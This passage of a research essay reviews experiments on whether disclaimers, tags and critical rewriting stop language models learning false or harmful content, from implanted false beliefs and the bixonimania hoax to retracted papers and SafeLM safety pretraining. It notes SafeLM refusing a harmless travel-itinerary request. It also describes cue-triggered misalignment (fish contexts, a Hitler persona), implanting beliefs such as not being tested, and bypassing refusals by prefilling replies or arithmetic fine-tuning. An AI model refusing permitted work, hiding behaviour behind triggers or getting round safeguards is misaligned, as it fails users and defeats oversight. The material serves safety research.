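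This is some evidence that a fictional frame reduces learning, but the model still preferred the novel's version in more than a third of comparisons. Each comparison was also between two conflicting claims. The training data may contain no date for the Halvern Bridge other than the false one, and a model can learn a claim from a less preferred source if no other source covers the subject. However, Li and colleagues found that models learned from newspaper-style text faster and more accurately even when there was no conflict, so the preference isn't only a way of settling disagreements.

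In a follow-up to their first biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li had already found a much larger effect in pretraining, using a token that marked useful text. One-eighth of the training text consisted of useful biographies, each appearing 100 times in varied wordings. The rest was junk: biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. The junk reduced the amount that models could store about the useful people by a factor of up to 20. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the reduction was only a factor of 2. With the token and 300 appearances of each useful biography, the models stored as much as they had from 100 appearances without junk.

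Nobody told the models what the token meant. Marking all the junk with a token also worked, but the junk wasn't false, only too rare to be worth memorising. A label may not work as well on a hoax that appears on hundreds of pages, because a model has to learn the hoax's content to predict those pages well.

Gao and colleagues suggest that web addresses might also help by letting a model prioritize useful sources, though grouping the documents alone might explain the benefit.

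### A tag that supplies a belief

In the experiment described earlier, Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in a tag before each training document. They call the method prompt-conditioned SDF. Ordinary SDF needs a separate training run for each set of false beliefs, but they wanted a single model that would believe any fact placed in the tag. Researchers could use such a model in safety tests, for example by making it believe that nobody is testing it.

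The researchers masked the tag during training, then tested the model on new false facts. The belief rate rose from 9% to 65% with 100 training facts and to 86% with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of facts raised the rate by roughly the same amount. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 16% with 100 training facts to about 60% with 4,000.

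The falsity readout checks these answers. At each middle layer, the researchers translated the model's internal activity into the ten words it pointed to most strongly, then counted words such as "false" and "wrong". At the end of a tag containing a false fact, the original Qwen3-8B averaged 0.534 such words, compared with 0.007 for a true fact. After training, the averages were 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones, so the model no longer seemed to distinguish the two.

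Training also lowered the readout for false statements placed in the prompt without the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. With the tag, the readout fell from 1.46 to 0.01 or less. Training had therefore made the model less likely to flag false statements in general, and adding the tag almost entirely removed its remaining tendency to flag them.

The beliefs were weaker under challenge. The researchers asked the model about a fact, told it to reconsider, then told it that authoritative references stated the opposite. The trained model maintained the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained with ordinary SDF on a single fact resisted challenges better. The falsity readout did not predict which facts the trained model would maintain, which is a reason not to treat it as a direct measure of belief.

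Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. This raised the belief rate on several tests, and the share of facts the model maintained when challenged rose to 55%. But the reward closely matched their definition of belief. They caution that training against a measure makes it harder to trust, and that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the facts any more than before.

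A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, mostly learned to follow the tag. After training, it acted on about 90% of new facts, but in at most 20% of cases it did so without citing the prompt.

The tag didn't automatically confine the false beliefs to prompts that contained it. When the researchers trained only on tagged documents, the belief rate without any tag was 56% at the lowest learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) and higher at the other two. To address this, they added ordinary requests that carried no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, with answers from the original model. Like the pages that give the bridge's true date without a hoax notice, these examples train the model to behave differently when the marker is absent. All three learning rates then produced the same belief with the tag, but only the lowest kept belief without the tag at its original level.

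### Learning a claim behind a condition

In all these experiments, the marker predicted something during training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags predicted whether a definition would help with later answers, the newspaper names predicted agreement with other biographies, and Allen-Zhu and Li's token predicted which people would appear again. Sutradhar and Roger's tag predicted the content of the document. By contrast, when Slocum and colleagues varied the prestige of their sources, every source supported the same claim, and the models' belief in it hardly changed.

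A marker that helps to predict something doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning the claims it accompanies. Slocum and colleagues' longer disclaimer also helped to predict the text below it, but the model still treated the plausible claims as true. Everyday disclaimers presumably also predict disagreement with other pages, and Llama 3.3's pretraining data must have included many of them. Whatever the model learned from them was too weak to stop it from learning a claim repeated in thousands of documents.

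A marker that keeps a claim out of a model's ordinary answers may not stop the model from learning it. The model may instead learn to use the claim only when a prompt contains the right cue. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the training losses on reliable and unreliable definitions were essentially identical, which suggests that the model could complete "plomak qwe" with "Curie" about as well as "qwerty bgn" with "Darwin". The model had learned the text of both kinds of definition, but the tag affected how much it used them when answering questions.

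Dubiński and colleagues used fish as the marker, without adding any label. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and none of the others did. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was on a road trip. The model had learned a wider tendency to misbehave that depended on the fish-related context.

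A cue can trigger the learned behaviour even if it means the opposite of the original marker. In another experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. After this training alone, the models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of tests that used the formatting from those 90 answers. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this in most copies. But using the same instruction at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the behaviour back at a substantial rate. When the training instruction was worded differently, only prompts very similar to it brought the behaviour back, so it is hard to predict how closely a prompt must match the training instruction to have this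 effect.

Tests with neutral prompts can't show whether a model failed to learn a behaviour or learned it only for other prompts. Tan and colleagues repeated their Spanish experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and used a neutral prompt to track the probability of certain replies during training. Capitalised English replies soon became almost certain, while Spanish replies in ordinary letters stopped gaining probability early on. The model may have learned little about replying in Spanish, or it may have learned to do so mainly when instructed.

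Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for the cues directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of bad advice, covering subjects such as medicine and finance, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 1.2% of the time without the instruction and 48.1% of the time with it. Part of that increase may come from the instruction itself, which tells the model to be malicious, but less direct prompts about risky or unusual advice also raised the rate.

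They then tried to predict which prompts would bring the behaviour back. A prompt's similarity in wording and meaning to the training instruction had a correlation of 0.67 with the rate of misaligned answers. The similarity between the model's internal activity for a prompt and its activity during training had a correlation of 0.89. In a version of the experiment with capital letters, the correlations were −0.24 for wording and meaning and 0.90 for internal activity. These results suggest that trying prompts that resemble a label isn't a reliable way to check whether the label kept a model from learning something, such as a hoax or text tagged as harmful. However, the results come from one family of models and don't prove that the internal similarity causes the behaviour to return.

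## Fake and retracted papers in deployed chatbots

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote or selected the training text, so they knew which claims carried a label and how often each one appeared. Commercial chatbots learn from the open web, where authors and journals mark false papers for human readers. Several groups have tested whether chatbots take account of these labels, but the results are hard to interpret because many chatbots also search the web before answering.

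### An invented eye condition

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a condition called bixonimania in early 2024. It was supposedly caused by blue light from screens, with pink eyelids as its main symptom. She wanted to show her students how information gets from the web into a chatbot's answers, as she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Her team described the condition in two blog posts and in two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review.

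The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 26 April. Its listed authors were Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep, none of whom exist. The paper reports a program that detects bixonimania with 92% accuracy, then adds that this is impressive because "this entire paper is made up". The discussion calls the condition "very rare, and made up", and the conclusions mention its "fictional nature".

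The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and reports a trial on fifty "made-up individuals". It lists the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery" as its funder, but contains no statement that the whole paper is invented. A specialist would also notice that the wavelengths given for blue light are those of green, yellow and red light, and that the participants' skin types include Q and Z, although the scale runs from I to VI.

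Neither abstract says that bixonimania is made up. The first says that it affects roughly 1 in 90,000 people, and the second calls it "recently identified". Anyone who read only the abstracts would have to work out from the odd details that something was wrong.

Chatbots soon described the condition as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some of the questions already used the word "bixonimania". When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses.

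The claim then entered a peer-reviewed journal without its disclaimer. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (2024), Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra called bixonimania "an emerging form" of dark circles under the eyes and said that research on the mechanism was under way. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made chatbots treat bixonimania as better established.

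The journal retracted the study 16 months later, on 30 March 2026. Its *Retraction* notice (2026) gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease", but doesn't name the disease. The preprint server's withdrawal statement for *Bixonimania* followed on 10 April, citing fabricated content. The hoax was international news by then, and several chatbots began to describe the condition as invented.

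### Web search or training data

Osmanovic Thunström presents the case mainly as a demonstration of how training data shapes a model, but the dates suggest that the chatbots used web search. The first preprint appeared four days before the end of April 2024, and developers need months to train and release a model. Any answer from that month must have come from a search or from what the model could guess from the question. The second preprint didn't exist yet. Some of the April answers may also predate the first preprint, and if so, the chatbots could have found only the blog posts. Scientific American and Smithsonian magazine describe the clues in the preprints, but neither mentions any in the blog posts.

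The small number of documents, two blog posts and two preprints, is another reason to doubt that training was responsible. Osmanovic Thunström herself expected the word to have too few mentions to show up in a model. Pretraining differs from the controlled experiments by Slocum and colleagues, and an unusual word may be easier to learn than a new claim about a familiar subject, but in those experiments belief in an implanted claim typically emerged after thousands of documents.

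In a later stunt, BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a web page about a fictional hot-dog-eating championship for technology reporters. Newser reports that Gemini, ChatGPT and Google's search summaries were repeating the invented claim within a day, while Anthropic's Claude did not. In an account quoted in eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026), Germain says that some chatbots suggested the page might be a joke, but seemed to take it more seriously for a while after he added "this is not satire". This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that chatbots do respond to a label in text they have just retrieved, even when the label is false.

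Corrections can spread in the same way. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before it published articles debunking them, then again afterwards. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors. Several models later gave the right answer and cited Full Fact's article, which they had evidently found online. Others didn't change their answers, including two Gemini models that continued to describe a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission as real.

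OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer access, which differs from the products most people use. Google also said that the models were out of date and that its consumer website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. The objection applies to much of this research, because outsiders can't tell from a chatbot's name which model produced an answer or whether the chatbot ran a search.

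Chatbots that search the web don't always repeat false claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that they handled falsehoods spread by governments better than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse, but still challenged the falsehoods more than half the time.

If the bixonimania answers came from search, they are evidence about how chatbots handle text in their input, and the chatbots may not have received the disclaimer. Search tools often pass a model short excerpts instead of whole documents. An excerpt from either abstract would have presented the condition as real and left out the disclaimer.

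### Asking models about retracted papers

Retracted papers offer a larger sample than a single hoax. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari, Katsirea and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 217 papers that had attracted wide attention online. Journals had retracted 173 of them, and the other 44 papers had raised concerns of some kind. The researchers asked the model to assess the quality of each paper 30 times.

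None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The model gave 190 of the papers fairly high scores, at or near the level of internationally excellent research. It mostly criticised the other 27 as weak, and in five cases it called the topic, but not the paper, controversial.

The model was asked to assess quality, so it could have learned of a retraction without mentioning it. Thelwall and colleagues also took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It answered yes, or leaned towards yes, about two-thirds of the time. At least one of the claims it endorsed had been known to be false for more than a decade. Two-thirds isn't an error rate, though, because a retracted paper can contain true claims.

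Thelwall followed this up in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026). He gave the titles and abstracts of 161 of the retracted papers to three open-weight models without web access and asked directly whether each paper had been retracted. All the retractions dated from before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%).

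The models had learned something about these retractions. They also judged 34,070 papers from eight journals, nearly all still valid, and from titles and abstracts they wrongly reported a retraction only 28 times in almost 49,000 answers. All three models identified the same 14 retracted papers, when independent answers would have produced less than one such case. These were probably the retractions covered most in the training data.

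The models were much less accurate about the details. Gemma 3 correctly reported the retraction of a well-known paper on superconductivity but attributed it to fabricated data and poor reproducibility, whereas the official notice concerned the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing. The models had apparently learned that something was wrong with the paper and supplied a typical reason for retraction.

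The models' low scores may understate what they had stored. Retractions are rare, so "no" is nearly always the right answer, and a model may need strong evidence before it answers "yes". Thelwall's prompt also told the models to answer from the title and abstract, and many did, replying that nothing in the text indicated a retraction. A prompt that asked them to recall news or criticism of the paper might have produced more correct answers.

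The study also accidentally tested labels in the prompt, because three of the papers from the eight journals had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When Thelwall supplied the full text, the models recognised these retractions in eight of nine cases. Three papers are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap between eight in nine and fewer than one in five is large. This fits the earlier evidence that models can apply a label in the prompt yet fail to apply what they learned about the same kind of label in training.

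### Reference lists and literature searches

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which ones had been retracted, as a careful author might. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who tops Retraction Watch's ranking of authors by number of retractions. Another 50 were papers by Boldt that remained valid, and the other 32 were by different researchers named J. Boldt.

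On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. The higher rate for Boldt suggests that the chatbots were partly judging papers by their author. If so, they had learned that Boldt was unreliable without learning exactly which papers the journals had withdrawn. Guessing by author is sensible, but it also discredits his valid work.

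Three months later, the researchers retested seven of the chatbots with the original prompt and a shorter one. This time the chatbots described some papers as "worth double-checking" or likely to be retracted. Metze considers such answers useless in practice. They may still describe a model's uncertainty better than a plain yes or no. The change could also reflect new models, different search results or ordinary variation between answers.

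In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. They followed the steps of a researcher's work, asking each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the retracted paper. They then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. Counts in the table are out of 15 papers.

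| Tool | All five answers correct | Included in an overview or list without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools are designed for scientific research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools did badly because several such tools rely on databases that their operators don't regularly update. If so, the failure comes from the database and is little evidence of how a language model treats labels.

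The scoring was strict, since a tool that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction got no credit. But a tool could avoid recommending a retracted paper by failing to find it. Labenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate poor retrieval from poor reasoning, and all the tools they tested now have newer versions.

### Why retractions are a weak test of labels

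Even with search turned off, a model may fail to report a retraction because its training data ended before the paper was retracted, not because training on the retraction label had no effect. Thelwall's nine-month gap largely deals with this problem, but few studies of commercial chatbots can do the same, because outsiders rarely know when a chatbot's training data ends.

A retraction also usually appears in a separate document from the claim. Suppose a history journal publishes an article dating the opening of the Halvern Bridge to 12 March 1931, then retracts it in a notice that gives only the article's title. When a model trains on the article, the notice isn't in its input, so it can't affect the model's prediction of the date. To answer a question about the bridge correctly, the model would have to connect the date with the article and the article with the notice. The models that Zhang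 and colleagues trained on plain statements often failed to make such connections.

The notice about the bixonimania citation is an even weaker correction, because it mentions only "a fictitious disease" and doesn't name bixonimania. A model could learn the whole notice without learning that bixonimania isn't real.

Meanwhile, archived copies of the original paper still circulate without the retraction notice, and other papers, news reports and Wikipedia articles may repeat its findings without mentioning the retraction. The findings of a widely cited paper may therefore appear in the training data many times without a label and only once or twice with one. The unlabeled texts train a model to predict the findings as ordinary facts, so a model that endorses them may have learned what most of the documents state.

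Retraction doesn't always mean that a finding is false, either. The papers tested by Labenbacher and colleagues included a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet, which its authors retracted because of errors in assigning participants to groups. They then published a new analysis with much the same conclusion. A model that presents that conclusion as valid is not making the same mistake as one that describes bixonimania as a real condition.

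The denials in the bixonimania preprints avoid several of these problems. They appeared on the same day as the claims, so a model whose training data included the full text would have received both. The first preprint is short enough for the claims and the denials to fit in one training sequence. It also leaves no doubt about what is false, since the condition doesn't exist. In these respects, the preprint is much more like the documents with disclaimers in Slocum and colleagues' experiment than a retracted paper is.

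Slocum and colleagues put their label at the top, but in the first bixonimania preprint, the plain statement that the paper is made up comes in the results, after the title, abstract and introduction have presented bixonimania as real. A denial this late can still affect learning, but a training set that kept only abstracts, as some collections of scientific papers do, would omit it.

Osmanovic Thunström also didn't compare the fake disease with a matching one described in similar papers without denials. The case therefore shows that the denials didn't prevent chatbots from presenting the disease as real, but not whether they made chatbots less likely to do so.

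Researchers can no longer run this test on new models with bixonimania. Since April 2026, many web articles have described the condition as a hoax, and these probably outnumber the original documents. A newer model that correctly identifies bixonimania as fake may have learned this from the news coverage. Studying the original disclaimers would require a model whose training data included the preprints but ended before the hoax became news, tested with web search turned off.

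## What critical framing changes when it is added during pretraining

Researchers who pretrain their own models can control how every document is framed. Maini and colleagues rewrote unsafe web pages into more than 100 billion tokens of text that explains the harm, and used it to train SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. SafeLM complied with far fewer harmful requests than an ordinary model, but this doesn't show how much of the harmful content it had learned.

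### How harmful pages become training text

The researchers gave each page a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), which determined how they treated it. A language model following a written rubric and a small classifier trained on 10,000 examples each scored the page, and the researchers used the higher score to miss as little harmful text as possible. Under the rubric, mild swearing gets a 1, a brief mention of weapons or crime gets a 3, and instructions for illegal or harmful acts get a 5.

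| Intervention | Source | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Recontextualization | Pages scored 1–3 | A rewritten page that explains the harm |
| Refusal dialogues | Pages scored 4–5 | A harmful request based on the page, and a reply that declines it |
| Moral education | The refusal dialogues | An article about the ethical principle involved |
| Harmfulness tags | Unsafe pages | The original page with a special token inserted throughout |

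For recontextualization, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each page in a randomly chosen format, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and child. Its instructions were to keep all the core ideas, explain why sensitive ideas were sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. With early prompts for a high-level overview, the model skipped important details. It kept more of them with a later prompt that included the instruction to "retain as much knowledge as possible".

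Unlike the single disclaimer that Slocum and colleagues put above each document, these explanations appear throughout the text, so a training sequence that starts mid-document should still contain some of them.

Suppose a web page recalls that teenagers in the 1950s climbed the Halvern Bridge through an unlocked gate in the east tower, and calls it the best view in town. A rewritten version might read:

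> In the 1950s, some teenagers climbed the Halvern Bridge through an unlocked gate in the east tower. This was illegal and very dangerous, because a fall from that height could have killed them.

A more cautious version might say only that young people once took dangerous risks on a local bridge. Both versions explain the harm, but only the first mentions the gate. Leaving out the gate fits the instruction to make each sentence safe on its own, but goes against the instruction to keep every idea.

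Maini and colleagues give an example in which rewriting removed some details. The original page describes a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version, a conversation between a mother and child, first explains what lynchings were and links them to racism, but it dates the postcard only to "a long time ago" and doesn't name the place. It also adds that the victims were hanging from trees, which the original doesn't say. The researchers found that harmful phrases were much rarer in the rewritten data, but counting phrases doesn't show how many facts were kept.

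Refusal dialogues probably preserve much less. The user's request has to contain something harmful from the page, but the assistant declines it, explains why and may suggest an alternative. A model then rewrote these dialogues as moral education articles, following instructions to focus on the ethical principle instead of the specific request. Little technical content is likely to survive both steps. Under the rubric, pages with instructions for illegal or harmful acts should become dialogues, so the results for recontextualization come mostly from pages that never contained a full procedure.

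Harmfulness tags amount to about 5% of the length of an unsafe page and never appear in safe ones. They leave the original text intact, so the model still has to learn the content to predict it well, as it does with text that carries a hoax notice.

The tags are mainly useful when the model is generating text. SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations at each step and estimates how likely the tag is to come next in each. It discards the half where the tag is most likely, then continues with the most probable text among the rest. SafeBeam therefore relies on the model having learned to recognise harmful text, and it steers the output without removing anything the model has learned.

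### What lowered the attack success rate

After the same kind of chat training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, all the models refused nearly every harmful request in four standard benchmarks. Maini and colleagues then trained them on harmless arithmetic problems, which is known to weaken refusals, and tested them again. Each row of the table from the third onward adds one intervention to the row above.

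| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after arithmetic training |
|---|---|
| All original text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| + rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 20.0% |
| + harmfulness tags | 8.4% |

Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 percentage points compared with safe pages alone, but by only 5.2 points compared with the original text. Most of the fall from 38.8% to 8.4% came from the other interventions. The paper attributes the largest gain to moral education, although by these figures it made the smallest difference, at 5.1 points. The researchers added the interventions in a fixed order, and a different order might have changed how much each one appeared to contribute.

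The tags worked much better in pretraining than when the researchers introduced them only in chat training, which left the rate at about 30%. It is less clear how much of their benefit depends on SafeBeam. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the tags as substantially less effective without it. However, *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested SafeLM without SafeBeam on the same four benchmarks after arithmetic training, always choosing the most likely next token. The attack success rate was 0.8%, compared with 14.2% for an ordinary model of the same size. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but SafeLM can evidently refuse most direct requests without SafeBeam.

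### Why compliance is a poor measure of knowledge

The attack success rate in the table probably doesn't measure hazardous knowledge, because removing every unsafe page from the training data raised it. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. When original harmful text was then put back with tags, the rate fell to its lowest level.

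The scoring also has little to do with accuracy. A classifier judged whether each reply was harmful and substantial, but its rules didn't require the instructions to work. A reply with made-up, useless instructions can therefore count as a successful attack, and a refusal counts as safe even if the model knows the correct instructions.

This problem is worse for small models, which often write replies that are hard to classify. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examined more than 700,000 safety judgments of 26 small models. Ambiguous judgments were strongly associated with output quality, and the models' ranking changed substantially depending on how the researchers treated those judgments. A low attack success rate might partly reflect a model's inability to write a coherent harmful answer.

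A model can also lower its rate by refusing harmless requests. Li and colleagues asked SafeLM for a Japan travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style, and it declined partly because the style was not "culturally appropriate". On a set of ordinary requests, it was helpful 88.7% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a model without safety pretraining. Maini and colleagues had found no such drop in helpfulness on a different set of harmless requests designed to sound harmful.

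SafeLM's refusals were also easy to bypass. When Li and colleagues supplied the opening of a compliant reply and let the model continue, 60.9% of SafeLM's replies were unsafe, close to the 64.2% for the model without safety pretraining. SafeLM's low rate of unsafe replies to direct requests therefore depended heavily on how the reply began. Their judge counted even vague or partial answers as unsafe, so these figures don't show that SafeLM had learned how to do what it described. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but the two rates are close enough that the main result probably doesn't depend on the details of their comparison.

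### Starting the interventions at different times

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, by several of the same researchers, used the same data and model size. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. One had the interventions from the start. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the run, and a fourth did so throughout.

The researchers tested these models before any chat training by having them continue the openings of harmful passages. Under ordinary sampling, in which the model picks at random from its most likely next tokens, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The safest models were those whose interventions began after 20% or 60% of training. With SafeBeam, starting the interventions at the beginning of training worked best, perhaps because the model had more time to learn which text the tag accompanied.

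Earlier interventions also made it easier for a simple classifier to tell safe text from harmful text using the model's internal activity, especially when the training data included tags. This suggests that the framing taught the models to recognise harm, but they could also have learned the harmful content.

The paper measured general ability with seven benchmarks. The best hint about knowledge comes from TriviaQA, which contains factual questions on many subjects.

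| Start of interventions | TriviaQA accuracy | Average of all seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| From the beginning | 12.7% | 37.2% |
| After 20% of training | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| After 60% of training | 5.8% | 35.6% |
| Never (safe text only) | 6.0% | 36.1% |

The model trained with the interventions from the start answered about twice as many TriviaQA questions correctly as the one trained only on safe text. The rewritten pages may have supplied facts that the safe pages lacked, which is what recontextualization is meant to do.

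However, the models also differed in how many refusal dialogues and moral education articles they saw. The researchers acknowledge this limitation but note that more intervention text didn't consistently make a model safer. They tested the interventions with and without tags, and a model trained with tags could have learned extra facts from the original pages. The rewritten text may also have helped for reasons unrelated to the harmful pages. A language model wrote it in a clear, explanatory style, and the researchers attribute the better benchmark results to efficient learning from such text. The rewriting model could also have added facts of its own.

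The results in the table don't fit a simple transfer of facts very well either. The model that received the interventions for the last 40% of training should have learned some of the additional facts, but it scored slightly below the model that received no interventions.

In ablations by Maini and colleagues, the model scored 34.6% on TriviaQA when trained on safe pages alone and 33.0% after they added rewritten versions of the unsafe pages. Training on all the original text gave 35.2%, only 0.6 points more than safe pages alone. TriviaQA scores therefore seem to depend very little on facts found only in unsafe pages, so we can't use them to judge whether rewriting preserves those facts.

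The two papers' scores also differ, although the interventions, model size and data were nearly the same. When the interventions were used from the start, accuracy was 12.7% in one paper and about 33% in the other. Differences in test format could cause this gap, since models sometimes fail to produce a stored fact when a question takes an unfamiliar form. Similarly, the increase from 6.0% to 12.7% might reflect a better ability to answer the test questions as well as more knowledge.

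### Whether SafeLM has less hazardous knowledge

A more direct test would measure what a model knows about the hazardous subject itself. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) provides expert-written questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity for this purpose. The developers removed sensitive information, so the biology questions measure related knowledge as a proxy for hazardous knowledge about biothreats. Neither Maini and colleagues nor the study of timing reports such a test.

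Shang and colleagues' main experiments transferred SafeLM's refusals to other models. A student model wrote replies to prompts from SafeLM's safety data, and the researchers trained it to bring its prediction at each token closer to SafeLM's. They measured the results with attack success rates and general benchmarks. They used the biology questions only in a separate experiment, where they applied the method to a different teacher and tested both it and its student. That teacher's developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data, so the scores don't measure what a model learns from critically framed text.

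The main experiments show that compliance with harmful requests can fall without much effect on general knowledge. After arithmetic training, a student with the same architecture as SafeLM had an attack success rate of 5.2%, compared with 14.2% for a version that received only ordinary safety training. The student scored 48.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and the other version scored 49.6%.

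Even if SafeLM were tested on the hazardous biology questions, a low score could simply mean that it is weak at multiple-choice questions. It scored only 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The safety interventions probably didn't cause this, because every model in the ablations by Maini and colleagues scored between 27% and 29% on MMLU, including the one trained on all the original text. A useful comparison would need models that score well above chance when trained on the original pages.

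### A test in which the answer has to be correct

Li and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 10,000 fictional drugs and 1,500 effects, some of them harmful. They trained small models from scratch on sentences about which drug causes which effect. They classed a sentence as acceptable if it starts with a drug and gives its harmful effect, because a patient might need to know about side effects, and as dangerous if it starts with a harmful effect and names a drug to cause it.

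All the models learned to refuse dangerous questions. The researchers then tried to get past the refusals, either by supplying the start of the reply or by training the model further on harmless facts. An attack counted as a success only if the model named a correct drug. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Treatment of the dangerous sentences | Start of reply supplied | After further training |
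|---|---|---|
| Removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten to describe the effect as dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Removed, with safety verdicts added to the remaining text | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The models trained on rewritten sentences gave correct dangerous answers more often than the models trained without them. Guessing among 10,000 drugs would almost never succeed, and the further training contained none of the answers. The model trained on rewritten sentences must therefore have learned the answers to at least 62.0% of the questions, even though its training text described the effects as dangerous.

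The models that never saw the dangerous sentences still answered many questions correctly because they could reverse the acceptable sentences. If a model learns that a drug causes heart failure, it may be able to name the drug when asked what causes heart failure. Removing all sentences about harmful effects brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

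The last row shows that even a test that checks the answer can underestimate what a model knows. The models in that row trained on the same facts as those in the first row, but with a short verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each passage. They learned to judge their own output and stop when it became unsafe. They gave far fewer dangerous answers, but their accuracy on harmless questions was 75.0%, so they had probably learned the facts about as well as the models in the first row.

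In a larger model trained on real web text, this protection weakened when the developer no longer controlled later training and use. Without those controls, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 0% to 20.8% after the model was trained on arithmetic. Arithmetic problems can't have taught the model anything harmful, so the additional unsafe replies drew on what it had already learned.

The fictional-drug experiment is the closest of these to a direct test of whether critical rewriting stops a model from learning content, and it suggests that rewriting doesn't. But it compared rewriting the sentences with removing them, so it doesn't show whether the rewritten versions taught less than the originals would have. The models also had only 135 million parameters, and each fact linked one or two drugs to an effect, which a fixed template can easily preserve. A language model that rewrites a long procedure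 has many more chances to leave out a step or change a quantity.

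## What this implies for weapons-relevant procedures

A developer can delete training text that could help someone make a weapon, or keep it and add warnings. In the fictional-drug experiment by Li and colleagues, models learned which drugs caused harmful effects even though the training text described those effects as dangerous. But each fact linked only one drug to one effect. It isn't clear that the result applies to procedures, which have steps, quantities and an order.

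Suppose a potters' handbook contains a recipe for a blue crackle glaze, with four powders by weight, a firing temperature and a cooling time. Below the recipe is a warning, "Decorative use only. Not safe for tableware," because the fired glaze can release metal into food. A potter who ignores the warning and glazes a soup bowl will get the same blue crackle as one who glazes a vase.

The case against relying on such warnings has three premises and a conclusion:

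1. A procedure is useful to someone who can obtain an accurate account of it.
2. A warning label does not deny that the account is accurate.
3. Training a model on a text teaches the model what the text contains, with or without a warning.
4. A warning label on its own therefore leaves the knowledge in place.

### How much accurate recall is worth

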